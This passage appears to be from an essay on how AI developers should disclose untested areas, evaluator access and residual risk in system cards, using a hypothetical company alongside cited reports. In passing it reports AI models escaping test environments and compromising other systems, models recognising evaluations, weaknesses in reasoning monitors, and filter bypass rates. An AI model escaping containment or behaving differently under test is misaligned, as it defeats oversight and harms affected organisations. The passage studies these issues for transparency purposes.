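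The similarly named *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate proposal for a short summary of a model's tests. The summary includes the languages and types of input that the developer tested. This entry alone would show that Norvane's marketing claim about thirty languages went beyond its testing. Dhar and colleagues also want a named evaluator and a link for every outside assessment, and a procedure for challenging the developer's claims, with a form, a responsible team and published deadlines.

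Their completed cards can be ambiguous, however. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, lists 63 languages but has only "N.A." under safety tests and outside assessments. A reader can't tell whether nobody ran such tests or somebody ran them without publishing the results.

### Five kinds of "not tested"

A report should keep at least five situations apart, because each leaves the reader with a different question to ask.

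| Kind | What the report should add | How Norvane might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | The reason, and any plan to test | "We have not tested long conversations. We plan to do so by March." |
| Inconclusive | The result, and why it settles nothing | "We saw no dangerous answers in 30 conversations about children's doses. The true rate could still be almost 10%." |
| Tested on another version | Which version, and what changed afterwards | "We tested jailbreaks on an April version, before the last round of training." |
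| Tested but withheld | The reason, and who has seen the material | "We withhold the pathogen prompts because they could help an attacker. An outside evaluator has read them." |
| No adequate test exists | What the company tried, and what it does instead | "We know of no good test of whether years of use make people less likely to ask a pharmacist." |

Published reports contain most of these, though rarely under such labels. In its 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risk. Google DeepMind left two tests out of a set on AI research because they needed internet access, which raised security concerns. Both are cases of "not attempted". Meta mentioned testing whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but did not disclose the scope or method of the tests. For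 DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the comparison's entry on these risks is "Not Mentioned", which could mean any of the five.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) is a clear example of relying on tests of another version. OpenAI made this model for biological research by training GPT-5.5 further. The card gives no results for abilities outside biology, because OpenAI considers them comparable to GPT-5.5's and gave both models the same safety training. Readers therefore know where to look for the missing results and why OpenAI thinks they apply. But OpenAI is still making a claim about the new model when it calls the two comparable, and repeating a few of the tests on the new model would support that claim better than the shared training does.

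A test can also move from one kind to another. OpenAI measured how well a second model, the monitor, could spot misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4's written reasoning. The results were substantially worse than for GPT-5 in two groups of tests. After reading samples, OpenAI's staff concluded that much of the decline probably came from graders that did not match what the monitor was checking for, though they could not rule out every other explanation. OpenAI will leave the two tests responsible out of future cards until it has repaired them.

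This is candid, and the explanation may well be correct. But OpenAI does not say what result it would have accepted as a real decline, so a reader can't know whether it would have scrutinized good scores on the same tests as closely. The result for GPT-5.4 is inconclusive. In later cards, it would be honest for OpenAI to state that it has no adequate version of these tests and to note what the old ones found. If OpenAI drops the tests without comment, people who start with the next card will not know that there was a problem.

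### GPT-5.4 Pro, released without its own card

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the slower, far more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. The system card covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026), two outside researchers argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. OpenAI had published Pro's scores on some capability tests, including 83.3% on a test of abstract reasoning where its closest rival scored 77.1%, but the researchers could find no safety results for Pro.

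They had noticed the gap by accident. While testing another model, they spent $6,000 running a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did so well that they looked for OpenAI's own results, and found that it had no card either. They thought a catastrophe highly unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's filters, and did not claim that GPT-5.4 Pro was dangerous. They wanted the data to judge how quickly risky abilities were improving.

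Mahajan and the co-author later corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that Pro is probably the same trained model as Thinking, with software that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best. OpenAI had already taken up the question with o3-pro, and the gap went back at least that far. Mahajan and the co-author conceded that they should have checked, and suggested "system" as a better word than "model". They still wanted separate results because people use the whole system.

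Nobody in the discussion spoke for OpenAI, but the commenter suggested its likely reasoning: if the underlying model is safe to release even when a malicious user builds software around it, it must also be safe with OpenAI's own software. That reasoning holds only if the tests of the underlying model brought out as much ability as Pro does, and OpenAI warns in its card that longer runs and other set-ups might bring out more. For GPT-5, OpenAI had tested the Pro version separately on biology, because running several lines of reasoning can raise scores and the model was already near a threshold.

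How much the gap matters depends on the risk. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as "High" in biology and cybersecurity, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards, so a somewhat better score for Pro would probably have changed little. OpenAI also judged that Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement, and this is the conclusion that a stronger version would be most likely to change.

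Mahajan and a co-author would have bet "significant money" that OpenAI did not test Pro as thoroughly as Thinking before release. They may be right, but a missing document does not prove that nobody ran the tests. OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing the results, or it may have relied on the results for Thinking. It could have distinguished these cases for readers with one sentence in the card.

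A few weeks later, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included such a sentence. It describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a different setting, and treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro's. OpenAI says it tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially affect the risk. It is unknown whether the criticism prompted this. thezvi, often a harsh critic of OpenAI's cards, thought the approach was fine in most cases.

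### How to describe outside evaluators

"External experts tested the model" could describe a month of unrestricted work or an afternoon with the public product. A reader needs to know who chose and paid the evaluators, what access and time they had, what they concluded, and whether they could publish freely.

Readers also learn little from an outside organisation's name unless the report states its role. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, SecureBio helped build some of the tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but SecureBio itself evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI. STREAM requires a developer that builds a test jointly with an outside organisation to say who did what. The report should also disclose any payment to the evaluator. An evaluator who hopes for more paid work has a reason to be lenient. This does not make the findings wrong, but readers can allow for it only if they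 know about the payment.

An evaluator's access determines what they could have found. According to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it has recognised a test. Companies give that access voluntarily. An evaluator who sees only final answers may report good behaviour without knowing that the model had recognised the test. The report should therefore say whether the evaluators could read the reasoning and switch off the safeguards, which version of the model they had, and for how many days. It should count the days they actually had, which may be fewer than the company agreed to, as happened to SecureBio with Astra.

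A developer should quote the evaluator's conclusion in the evaluator's own words. In a report on two pre-release versions of a model, SecureBio stated that it ran four question-and-answer tests on the newer one and specified the reasoning setting. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". A developer could truthfully write that SecureBio had tested its model and leave out that conclusion.

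Evaluators' freedom to publish matters because outsiders often have no other source of information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credited the companies for reporting this but added that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what had happened. A discussion under the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* mentions evaluators who worry about losing access if they speak out. This evidence is second-hand and weak, but a developer can address the worry by stating whether it had a right to approve, delay or edit the evaluator's report.

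These details will become more important as outside evaluators gain access to companies' operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have committed to giving them this access. A company that announces such an arrangement tells readers what the evaluators may see, but it should also report what they found.

### A vague claim, rewritten

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company tested and whether that matches what it claims. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about a model's general reasoning. A company can ask the same two things about its own draft. Suppose the first draft of Norvane's safety statement has the six sentences on the left.

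| Draft | What is wrong with it | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| "We rigorously tested Lantern 2 on medicines." | "Rigorously" replaces the conditions | "We asked the released version of Lantern 2 1,000 questions about doses and drug interactions, once each, in English, in fresh conversations and without web search." |
| "Its answers are safe." | Pharmacists found dangerous ones, and the rate depends on the filter | "With our filter on, pharmacists judged 6 of the 1,000 answers dangerous (95% interval 0.2% to 1.3%). Without it, they judged 40 dangerous. The filter is off by default for programmers who connect their own software. We added it after the first run and reused the questions, so it may do worse on new ones." |
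| "You can rely on it in thirty languages." | No test bears on 29 of them | "We have not tested answers about medicines in any language but English, in long conversations or with web search, which is on in the chat product." |
| "Lantern cannot help anyone make a biological weapon." | A rule-out claim based on weak elicitation | "Our staff asked for help with a dangerous pathogen 20 times in plain English, and Lantern refused each time. They did not try to get around the refusals, so we do not know what help the model could give." |
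| "Independent experts verified our results." | Nobody outside Norvane tested the model | "We chose and paid Corrib Lab to read our 20 pathogen prompts and Lantern's replies, which took two days. It confirmed that we describe them accurately. It did not test the model. It may publish its findings without our approval." |
| "We are confident that Lantern is ready." | No result could have counted against it | "We did not decide in advance how many dangerous answers would have stopped the release." |

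Norvane can fill in the right-hand column from facts it already has, without running new tests. Some of those facts are embarrassing, and seeing them written down might persuade Norvane to do more work on the pathogen test before publishing anything.

More work will not fix the problem in the last row, because Norvane has already seen the result. If it now announced that it would have stopped at ten dangerous answers in 1,000, nobody would have reason to believe that it chose that figure before seeing the result. For Lantern 3, it can set a limit and give it to an outside party before testing begins.

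## How to state the risk that remains

Some people will try to make Lantern explain how to drug someone without that person's knowledge. Norvane can reduce this risk but can't remove it, so its documents have to describe the risk that remains. To do this, Norvane names the hazard, estimates the risk without safeguards, measures how much the safeguards stop, works out the remaining risk and decides whether it is acceptable. A reader may accept every figure and still think the remaining risk is too high.

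Safety engineers had words for these steps long before chat models. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. It uses "residual risk" as Norvane does, for the risk that remains after safeguards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and says that what is tolerable depends on the context and society's current values. By that definition, Lantern can be safe and still have a known residual risk, but no test can establish that it is safe, because no test measures what society will tolerate.

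The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses who should be told about remaining risks. In Manage 1.4 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, it asks organisations to document negative residual risks to downstream acquirers of an AI system and to its end users. NIST describes residual risk there as the sum of all unmitigated risks. Elsewhere, as Samadi notes in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (2026), NIST defines it as the risk remaining after treatment. The second definition is better for Norvane because the filter mitigates this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Manage 1.4 also names only acquirers and users, and a victim of drink spiking may be neither.

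Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. A general chat model is not automatically a high-risk system, but checking the overall risk is good practice for any product, because twenty individually tolerable risks may add up to an intolerable one. The Act sets no number for "acceptable", but it requires providers to first design out risk as far as is technically feasible, then control what they can't eliminate, and also inform the people who deploy the system. Under these rules, Norvane could not replace a filter with a notice that Lantern can make mistakes.

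### Forty dangerous answers a month

Norvane collects 500 attacks that get a usable answer about drugging someone when the filter is off. With the filter on, 10 of them still work, a miss rate of 2%. The rule of three applies only when a test finds no failures, so Norvane uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. If a test of *n* attacks gives a miss rate *r*, the limits are

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

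where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *r* = 0.02 and *n* = 500, the limits are about 1.1% and 3.6%.

Norvane estimates from its logs that people make 2,000 such attempts a month. At a miss rate of 2%, about 40 get through each month. The interval for the miss rate puts the monthly average between about 22 and 73. Even if the true miss rate were exactly 2%, the count would vary by chance, falling between about 28 and 52 in most months.

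The interval accounts only for the chance variation from testing these 500 attacks rather than others like them. It doesn't account for new kinds of attack. If someone publishes a technique that gets past the filter half the time and people use it 100 times a month, another 50 answers will get through each month, raising the total to about 90.

The interval also leaves out attempts that Norvane never detects. Even a precisely measured miss rate doesn't cover conversations that never pass through the filter, and Anthropic found an extreme case of this in its own systems. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not work between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. An internal setting had switched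 off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, and Anthropic found no clearly malicious use. Anthropic had not treated these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report.

Norvane's count also leaves out severity. It covers answers, but the important number is how many people come to harm. If one answer in 40 leads to an attack on someone, there is about one victim a month. If one in 1,000 does, there is about one every two years. Norvane has no data to show which figure is closer, and some of the people asking could have found the same information elsewhere. It should publish the figure of 40 answers a month and admit that it can't convert this into a number of injuries.

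Norvane can't tell from separate tests how much a second filter would help. Suppose the new filter also misses 2% of attacks. If the two filters fail independently, fewer than one attempt a month would get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 40 still would. Norvane has to run the 500 attacks against the two filters together to find out.

This matters for large developers as well, because they rely on several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes barriers along the whole chain of steps an attacker would need to complete, and reports that the cyber safeguards for the company's flagship model, Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This is encouraging but doesn't establish the residual risk. A safeguard that used to stop 5 attacks in 100 and now stops 50 has improved tenfold but still misses half. Some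 of the additional blocked activity may also have been harmless, and OpenAI acknowledges that its measures hinder benign users.

### What "very low", "low" and "sufficiently minimize" describe

Developers have no monthly counts to multiply for catastrophic risks, so they mostly state their judgement in words. The phrases below are all from 2026.

| Wording | Model | What the phrase describes |
|---|---|---|
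| "Very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models | Claude Sonnet 5, June | Risk from misaligned actions, after safeguards |
| "Very low" | Claude Opus 5, July | The same |
| "Low" | Claude Opus 5.5, September | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, after safeguards |
| "Sufficiently minimize" | GPT-5.6, July | Whether the safeguards are good enough for release |
| "Cannot rule out" the Critical level | GPT-6 Astra, August | What the model may be able to do in cybersecurity |

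The five models can't be ranked by these phrases, because the phrases describe different things. Anthropic's ratings describe the residual risk. OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.6 describes the decision that follows from that risk, and its wording for Astra describes the model's ability before any safeguards are applied.

Anthropic's phrase dates from October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported this as "low, but not negligible". The missing "very" matters because six months later Anthropic announced a change equal to the difference between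 "very low" and "low".

The ratings in between depend on earlier ones. The later cards refer to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic argued that the model was less capable than others already on general release and did not seem to behave more worryingly, so it did not significantly raise the risk above the level in that assessment. Anthropic made a similar argument for Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5. Neither card's section on alignment risk gives a number or a definition for "very low". The comparisons are sensible, but they can't reveal an error in the assessment they start from. Samadi points out that, under Anthropic's own policy, its Risk Reports are supposed to cover the absolute risk that remains after mitigation, and a reader who wants that has to go back to those reports.

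Readers can also easily mistake what Anthropic is rating. In the summary of the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic writes that Sonnet 5 poses very low risk, but higher than previous Sonnet models. In the full discussion, however, the rating covers harm from misaligned actions by "our models" in general, and the comparison is with everything Anthropic released before Mythos Preview. This probably explains why Sonnet 5 has a worse rating than its predecessor even though it did better on most measures of alignment. For Opus 5, the summary gives the risk only as "very low", and the qualification that it is higher than before Mythos Preview appears 30 pages later.

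In August, Anthropic raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low". In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It then carried the rating over to Opus 5.5. Anthropic had reassessed its models as a group between the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the "very low" on the Opus 5 card is presumably out of date too. Someone who compares only those two cards, however, might conclude that the newer model is more dangerous. A line on the Opus 5.5 card giving the previous rating and the reason for the change would have prevented this misunderstanding.

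Outside accounts of the change differ. The Russian article presents the new misalignment rating as a consequence of the classifier gap, but Anthropic gives a different reason. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) links the gap to a different rating, the one for known chemical and biological weapons. It also reports that two of four ratings worsened, though neither rose above "low".

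Anthropic may have changed the outcome it rates along with the word. It wrote of "significantly harmful outcomes" for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and of "catastrophic harm" for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If Anthropic means the same thing by both, it should use one phrase. If catastrophic harm is the narrower category, the increase is larger than it looks.

Anthropic has also been inconsistent within the Sonnet 5 card. On page 12, it writes that safeguards make the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". On page 23, it describes the same risk as "very low but not negligible". Both passages refer readers to the latest Risk Report for the reasoning. One of the two wordings may be a slip. But if "low" and "very low" are separate levels on a scale, one passage must be wrong, and a reader of the card can't tell which.

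OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" comes from its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. A model that reaches the High level in a dangerous field needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. The 2025 version of the framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't quantify "sufficiently". Readers can therefore learn from OpenAI's sentence that the company considers its own condition for release met, but not how much risk remains.

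For more common harms, OpenAI gives numbers. By replaying past conversations, as it had for GPT-5.4, it forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with the new model. To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real record. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. The forecasts cover what the model itself writes, so later filters may catch some of it. OpenAI concludes that the model meets its "safety bar" but doesn't define the bar in that passage. Readers can still judge whether the increase in sexual content is acceptable, because OpenAI has published its size.

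"Cannot rule out" gives no probability either. It can describe a model that almost certainly has the ability or one that probably doesn't. OpenAI used the phrase for Astra in early August as a reason for stronger precautions, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified the model as Critical. For a month, readers could not know how close OpenAI was to that conclusion.

A single label can also hide mixed results. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "Medium" for persuasion. According to Samadi, the model's voice had scored low, and only its text had "marginally" crossed into medium. Samadi suspects that the "Medium" rating gets repeated more widely than the qualifier "marginally".

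### Whether outsiders can check a rating

Writing about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most of these claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on them. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, and scientists outside the companies could form their own views. The public could also tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, which it can't do if the evaluator releases only a verdict.

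Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, and evaluators would gain work and influence if companies took her advice. They would also face more criticism, so her advice isn't simply self-interested. She concedes that full openness is impossible because companies need to protect trade secrets. Her own team published its methods but not its prompts or code.

Developers have a good reason to rely on overall judgement. According to Samadi, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by weighing all the evidence, including how robust each test is. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't specify in advance exactly which tests will decide the matter or which safeguards will be enough, and asks for a strong argument instead. Fixed rules would be easier to check but could give worse answers, particularly when models become too capable for the tests. Anthropic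 once used a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of them, so Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model.

The same card gives an example of using judgement to correct a score. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as the restricted Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt, after giving up on part of the goal, and none in another. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model for developing novel weapons.

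That conclusion seems reasonable to me as far as three runs can support one, and readers can assess it because Anthropic described the runs.

They can't do the same for the experience of Anthropic's staff, or for its internal measures of how much Claude speeds up research, which Anthropic mostly withholds for competitive reasons. Cotra's proposal requires developers to show what they judged, not to replace judgement with a formula. Where they have shown it, as with the proteins, a critic can object that the experiment was small or ask whether an equally small one would have counted against release.

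Breaking a rating into smaller claims helps only if the words in those claims have fixed values. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* supports its misalignment rating with eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment present in all contexts is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail against it. If they mean 1% and 70%, the chance is 0.3%. These percentages are illustrative, but both pairs are fair readings of the words, and the results differ almost sevenfold.

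So far, outsiders checking the August report have relied mostly on the report itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers in this position can tell whether a rating follows from the evidence they are given, but not whether important evidence is missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was moderately reassured, presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

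One case gives some reason to question that presumption. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. According to the Russian article, the model's review described the report as mostly candid, but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the most informative incident was missing. A model's opinion of its own developer's report is weak evidence, but Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

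### A model entry for one remaining risk

Anthropic has summarised an earlier risk assessment in a table with rows for current mitigations, future plans and the overall rating. Norvane can use the same format for the risk that Lantern helps someone drug another person. The entry for this risk includes the conditions under which the assessment is valid, which the EU also expects from developers of the most capable models.

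| Entry | What Norvane writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Lantern explains how to drug someone without their knowledge. |
| Who bears it | Anyone a user might target, including people who have never used Lantern. |
| Estimate | About 40 such answers a month, based on a 2% miss rate in 500 test attacks and about 2,000 attempts a month. We do not know how many lead to harm. |
| Uncertainty | 22 to 73 answers a month from the size of the test alone. New kinds of attack, or attempts missing from our logs, could push the number higher. |
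| Safeguard | A filter checks each answer before the user sees it. It stopped 490 of the 500 attacks. |
| Conditions of validity | The filter is on, attackers use methods like those we tested, attempts stay near 2,000 a month, and nobody outside Norvane can retrain the model. |
| What the reader should do | Developers: switch the filter on, since it is off by default in your own software, and test it there. Users: report any answer of this kind. Regulators: ask us which attacks we tested and how we count attempts. |

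Norvane's decision belongs directly below the table, along with who made it and what result would lead Norvane to reverse it: "Our safety board judged this risk acceptable on 3 March because carers and nurses need accurate information about sedatives. If we find more than 100 such answers in a month, we will block the subject until we have improved the filter."

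## What readers infer from silence, approval and headlines

A regulator who reads Norvane's entry on drink spiking can see what Norvane measured and what it could not. Most people will never open that document. They will hear that Norvane has released Lantern, perhaps see a headline, and infer the rest. Researchers have hardly studied how people make these inferences with AI documents. They know more about how people make them with medicines and in simple games played for money, where people make mistakes that Norvane should expect from its own readers.

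### Silence about a test

Suppose Norvane's system card has no entry for long conversations. Economic theory predicts that readers will assume the worst. Several economists developed the argument around 1980 for markets where sellers can prove what they disclose and disclosure costs little. Buyers can't tell silent sellers apart, so they expect the same quality from all of them. The best silent seller therefore gains by disclosing. That lowers the average quality of those still silent, so the next best discloses too, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI, companies would report the gaps in their testing without being required to.

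*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a two-player game. A sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or leaves the message blank. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. If every sender left a blank, receivers would do best to guess 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would gain by reporting. A blank would then mean 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, so senders with a 3 would also report. Senders with a 2 would then report for the same reason, so in theory a blank means 1.

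In the working paper, revised in 2018, Jin and colleagues report on 324 people who each played 45 rounds. The table covers the 114 who kept the same role throughout and never learned how good their guesses were.

| Secret number | Senders who reported it | Receivers' average guess after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 42% | 2.20 |
| 3 | 82% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 95% | 3.90 |
| 5 | 97% | 4.71 |

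When a sender left the report blank, these receivers guessed 2.24 on average, but the true average was 1.73, so their suspicion of silence was too weak. Senders with the worst number, 1, therefore benefited from staying silent, since they could expect a guess of 2.24 after a blank and only 1.25 after a report.

Receivers did about as badly when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payments by ten. Other groups switched between the two roles, so they knew from experience why a sender might leave a blank, but without feedback they still guessed too high. Showing them at the end how often senders had reported each number made no significant difference either. Learning the true number after every round did help. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who got this feedback guessed about 1.50 after a blank, when the true average was 1.46.

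Lantern's users will rarely get feedback like that. Someone given a wrong dose in a long conversation may never find out, and even if they do, they are unlikely to connect the error with a missing entry in a system card. The game also made silence easy to notice, because receivers saw the blank and knew that the sender had a number. A reader of a system card has to know that a test could exist before noticing that it is absent. The researchers who found no safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro had started looking only after running an earlier Pro model by mistake. For both reasons, ordinary readers of AI documents are probably more trusting than the players were.

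But assuming the worst is less reliable with AI than in the game. Norvane may be silent about long conversations because it never tested them, or because it has a security reason to withhold the results. A reader who treats every gap as a hidden failure will sometimes be unfair.

Norvane can prevent both errors by listing what it did not test, sorted into the kinds of "not tested" described earlier. Jin and colleagues did not try such a list, but their results give it some support, since receivers who were told a bad number guessed close to it. The results also suggest that companies will not volunteer the list when the news is bad. Jin and colleagues think disclosure may need to be mandatory where feedback is slow, though they note growing evidence that a mandate may not be enough.

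### Release as a guarantee

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when it concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms. Approval does not mean that the benefits are large or that anyone knows all the serious side effects, as the physicians Schwartz and Woloshin explain in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*. In 2011, they published a randomised trial that examined what 2,944 US adults believed about approval and how they chose between drugs. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

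The participants then chose between two cholesterol drugs and between two heartburn drugs. One cholesterol drug reduced heart attacks, while the other had only been shown to lower cholesterol. One heartburn drug was new, while the other had been on the market for eight years. For each pair, a third of the participants got no explanation, a third got a short one, and the rest got the short explanation and advice on which kind of drug to ask for. The explanations were 23 and 37 words long (Henry, 2011, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*). The first was that nobody knew whether the second cholesterol drug would help patients feel better or live longer. The other was that rare but serious side effects may emerge once more people have used a new drug.

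| Drug with less uncertainty | No explanation | Short explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% chose it | 71% | 71% |
| Older heartburn drug | 34% chose it | 53% | 53% |

The advice had no additional effect on these choices. People who learned what was uncertain could work out for themselves which drug to prefer. But nearly half of those who read about new drugs still chose the new one, and Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) notes that all the choices were hypothetical.

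Later work supports this. When Cherla told people about one weakness in the evidence for a new cancer drug, the share willing to take it fell from 67.4% to 57.3%. Physicians' opinions may be harder to change. Pink Sheet's *Pitching Drugs To Physicians* reports an FDA study in which stating the limits of the data helped physicians judge the data more appropriately but did not change their overall view of the drug's benefits.

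Professional training does not prevent people from misunderstanding drug approval. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports that 91% of pharmacists surveyed knew that approval typically means that benefits outweigh harms, but 83% wrongly thought that it requires clinically or statistically significant results. Only 9.6% of those invited took part, so the true figures could be quite different. For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 American breast-cancer patients. Many understood approval much as the FDA does, but others took it to mean that a drug helps most people or is better than the standard treatment.

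Nobody seems to have asked the public what it thinks the release of an AI model guarantees. Release ought to reassure people less than approval does, because the developer usually makes the decision itself. Readers may give release less weight for that reason, or they may assume that some agency has checked the model. The 39% figure is about the FDA and can't be applied to Norvane.

The finding about short explanations is more likely to carry over, since it concerns how people respond to a plain statement about a new product. Norvane could put this in its product notice: "Lantern 2 is new. Serious errors that our tests missed may appear once many people use it. We have tested its answers about medicines only in English." This 27-word statement is more specific than a notice that Lantern can make mistakes. It may still work less well than the drug explanations did, because people in the trial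 could switch to another drug at no cost, whereas a Lantern user has to find a pharmacist.

Schwartz and Woloshin also recommend marking every new drug for its first few years, as European regulators do with a black triangle and a line about additional monitoring. A developer could similarly mark a new model for its first months. They add that a warning about uncertainty is not enough unless readers are also told how large the benefits and harms are. They present these figures in a table called a Drug Facts Box.

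### Reading too much into a clear chart

A reader can understand everything a document states and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people in the UK several explanations of a simple model that predicts a person's risk of disease. For each explanation, people judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

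One explanation was a bar chart of how important each body measurement was to the model overall. Readers could learn from it that glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher insulin reading would raise or lower the predicted risk, because the chart didn't show the direction of each effect. With this chart, 68% of readers correctly judged the statement it gave enough information to settle. Across all four kinds of explanation, that figure ranged from 50% to 85%, but at most 39% recognised that they could not infer an answer about the statement the explanation left open. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Readers who wrongly inferred an answer from the bar chart were also more confident than those who saw its limits.

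The format of the test may explain some of this, since people expect a question to have an answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" for about two of the eight questions, although it was the right answer to four.

Xuan and colleagues' data suggest that people who understood more of what the explanations stated were not significantly better at seeing what was missing. The researchers draw a stronger conclusion, that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading, but their data support this only in part. People found the model's full structure hard to understand, yet they were not significantly better at seeing its limits than the bar chart's. They did best with a sentence naming the smallest change that would alter the prediction, which is where the 39% comes from.

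Of these experiments, this one is closest to a system card, though its models were tiny by comparison. Nearly four in five participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, so they resemble Lantern's users more than the developers who build on it.

Norvane's result would make a clear chart, with one bar showing 40 dangerous answers without the filter and another showing 6 with it. Many readers would conclude that the filter removes 85% of the danger in any conversation. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out, although they tested neither. Norvane could print a sentence under the bars: "This chart does not show how well the filter works in long conversations or in languages other than English."

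### Limits that disappear between documents

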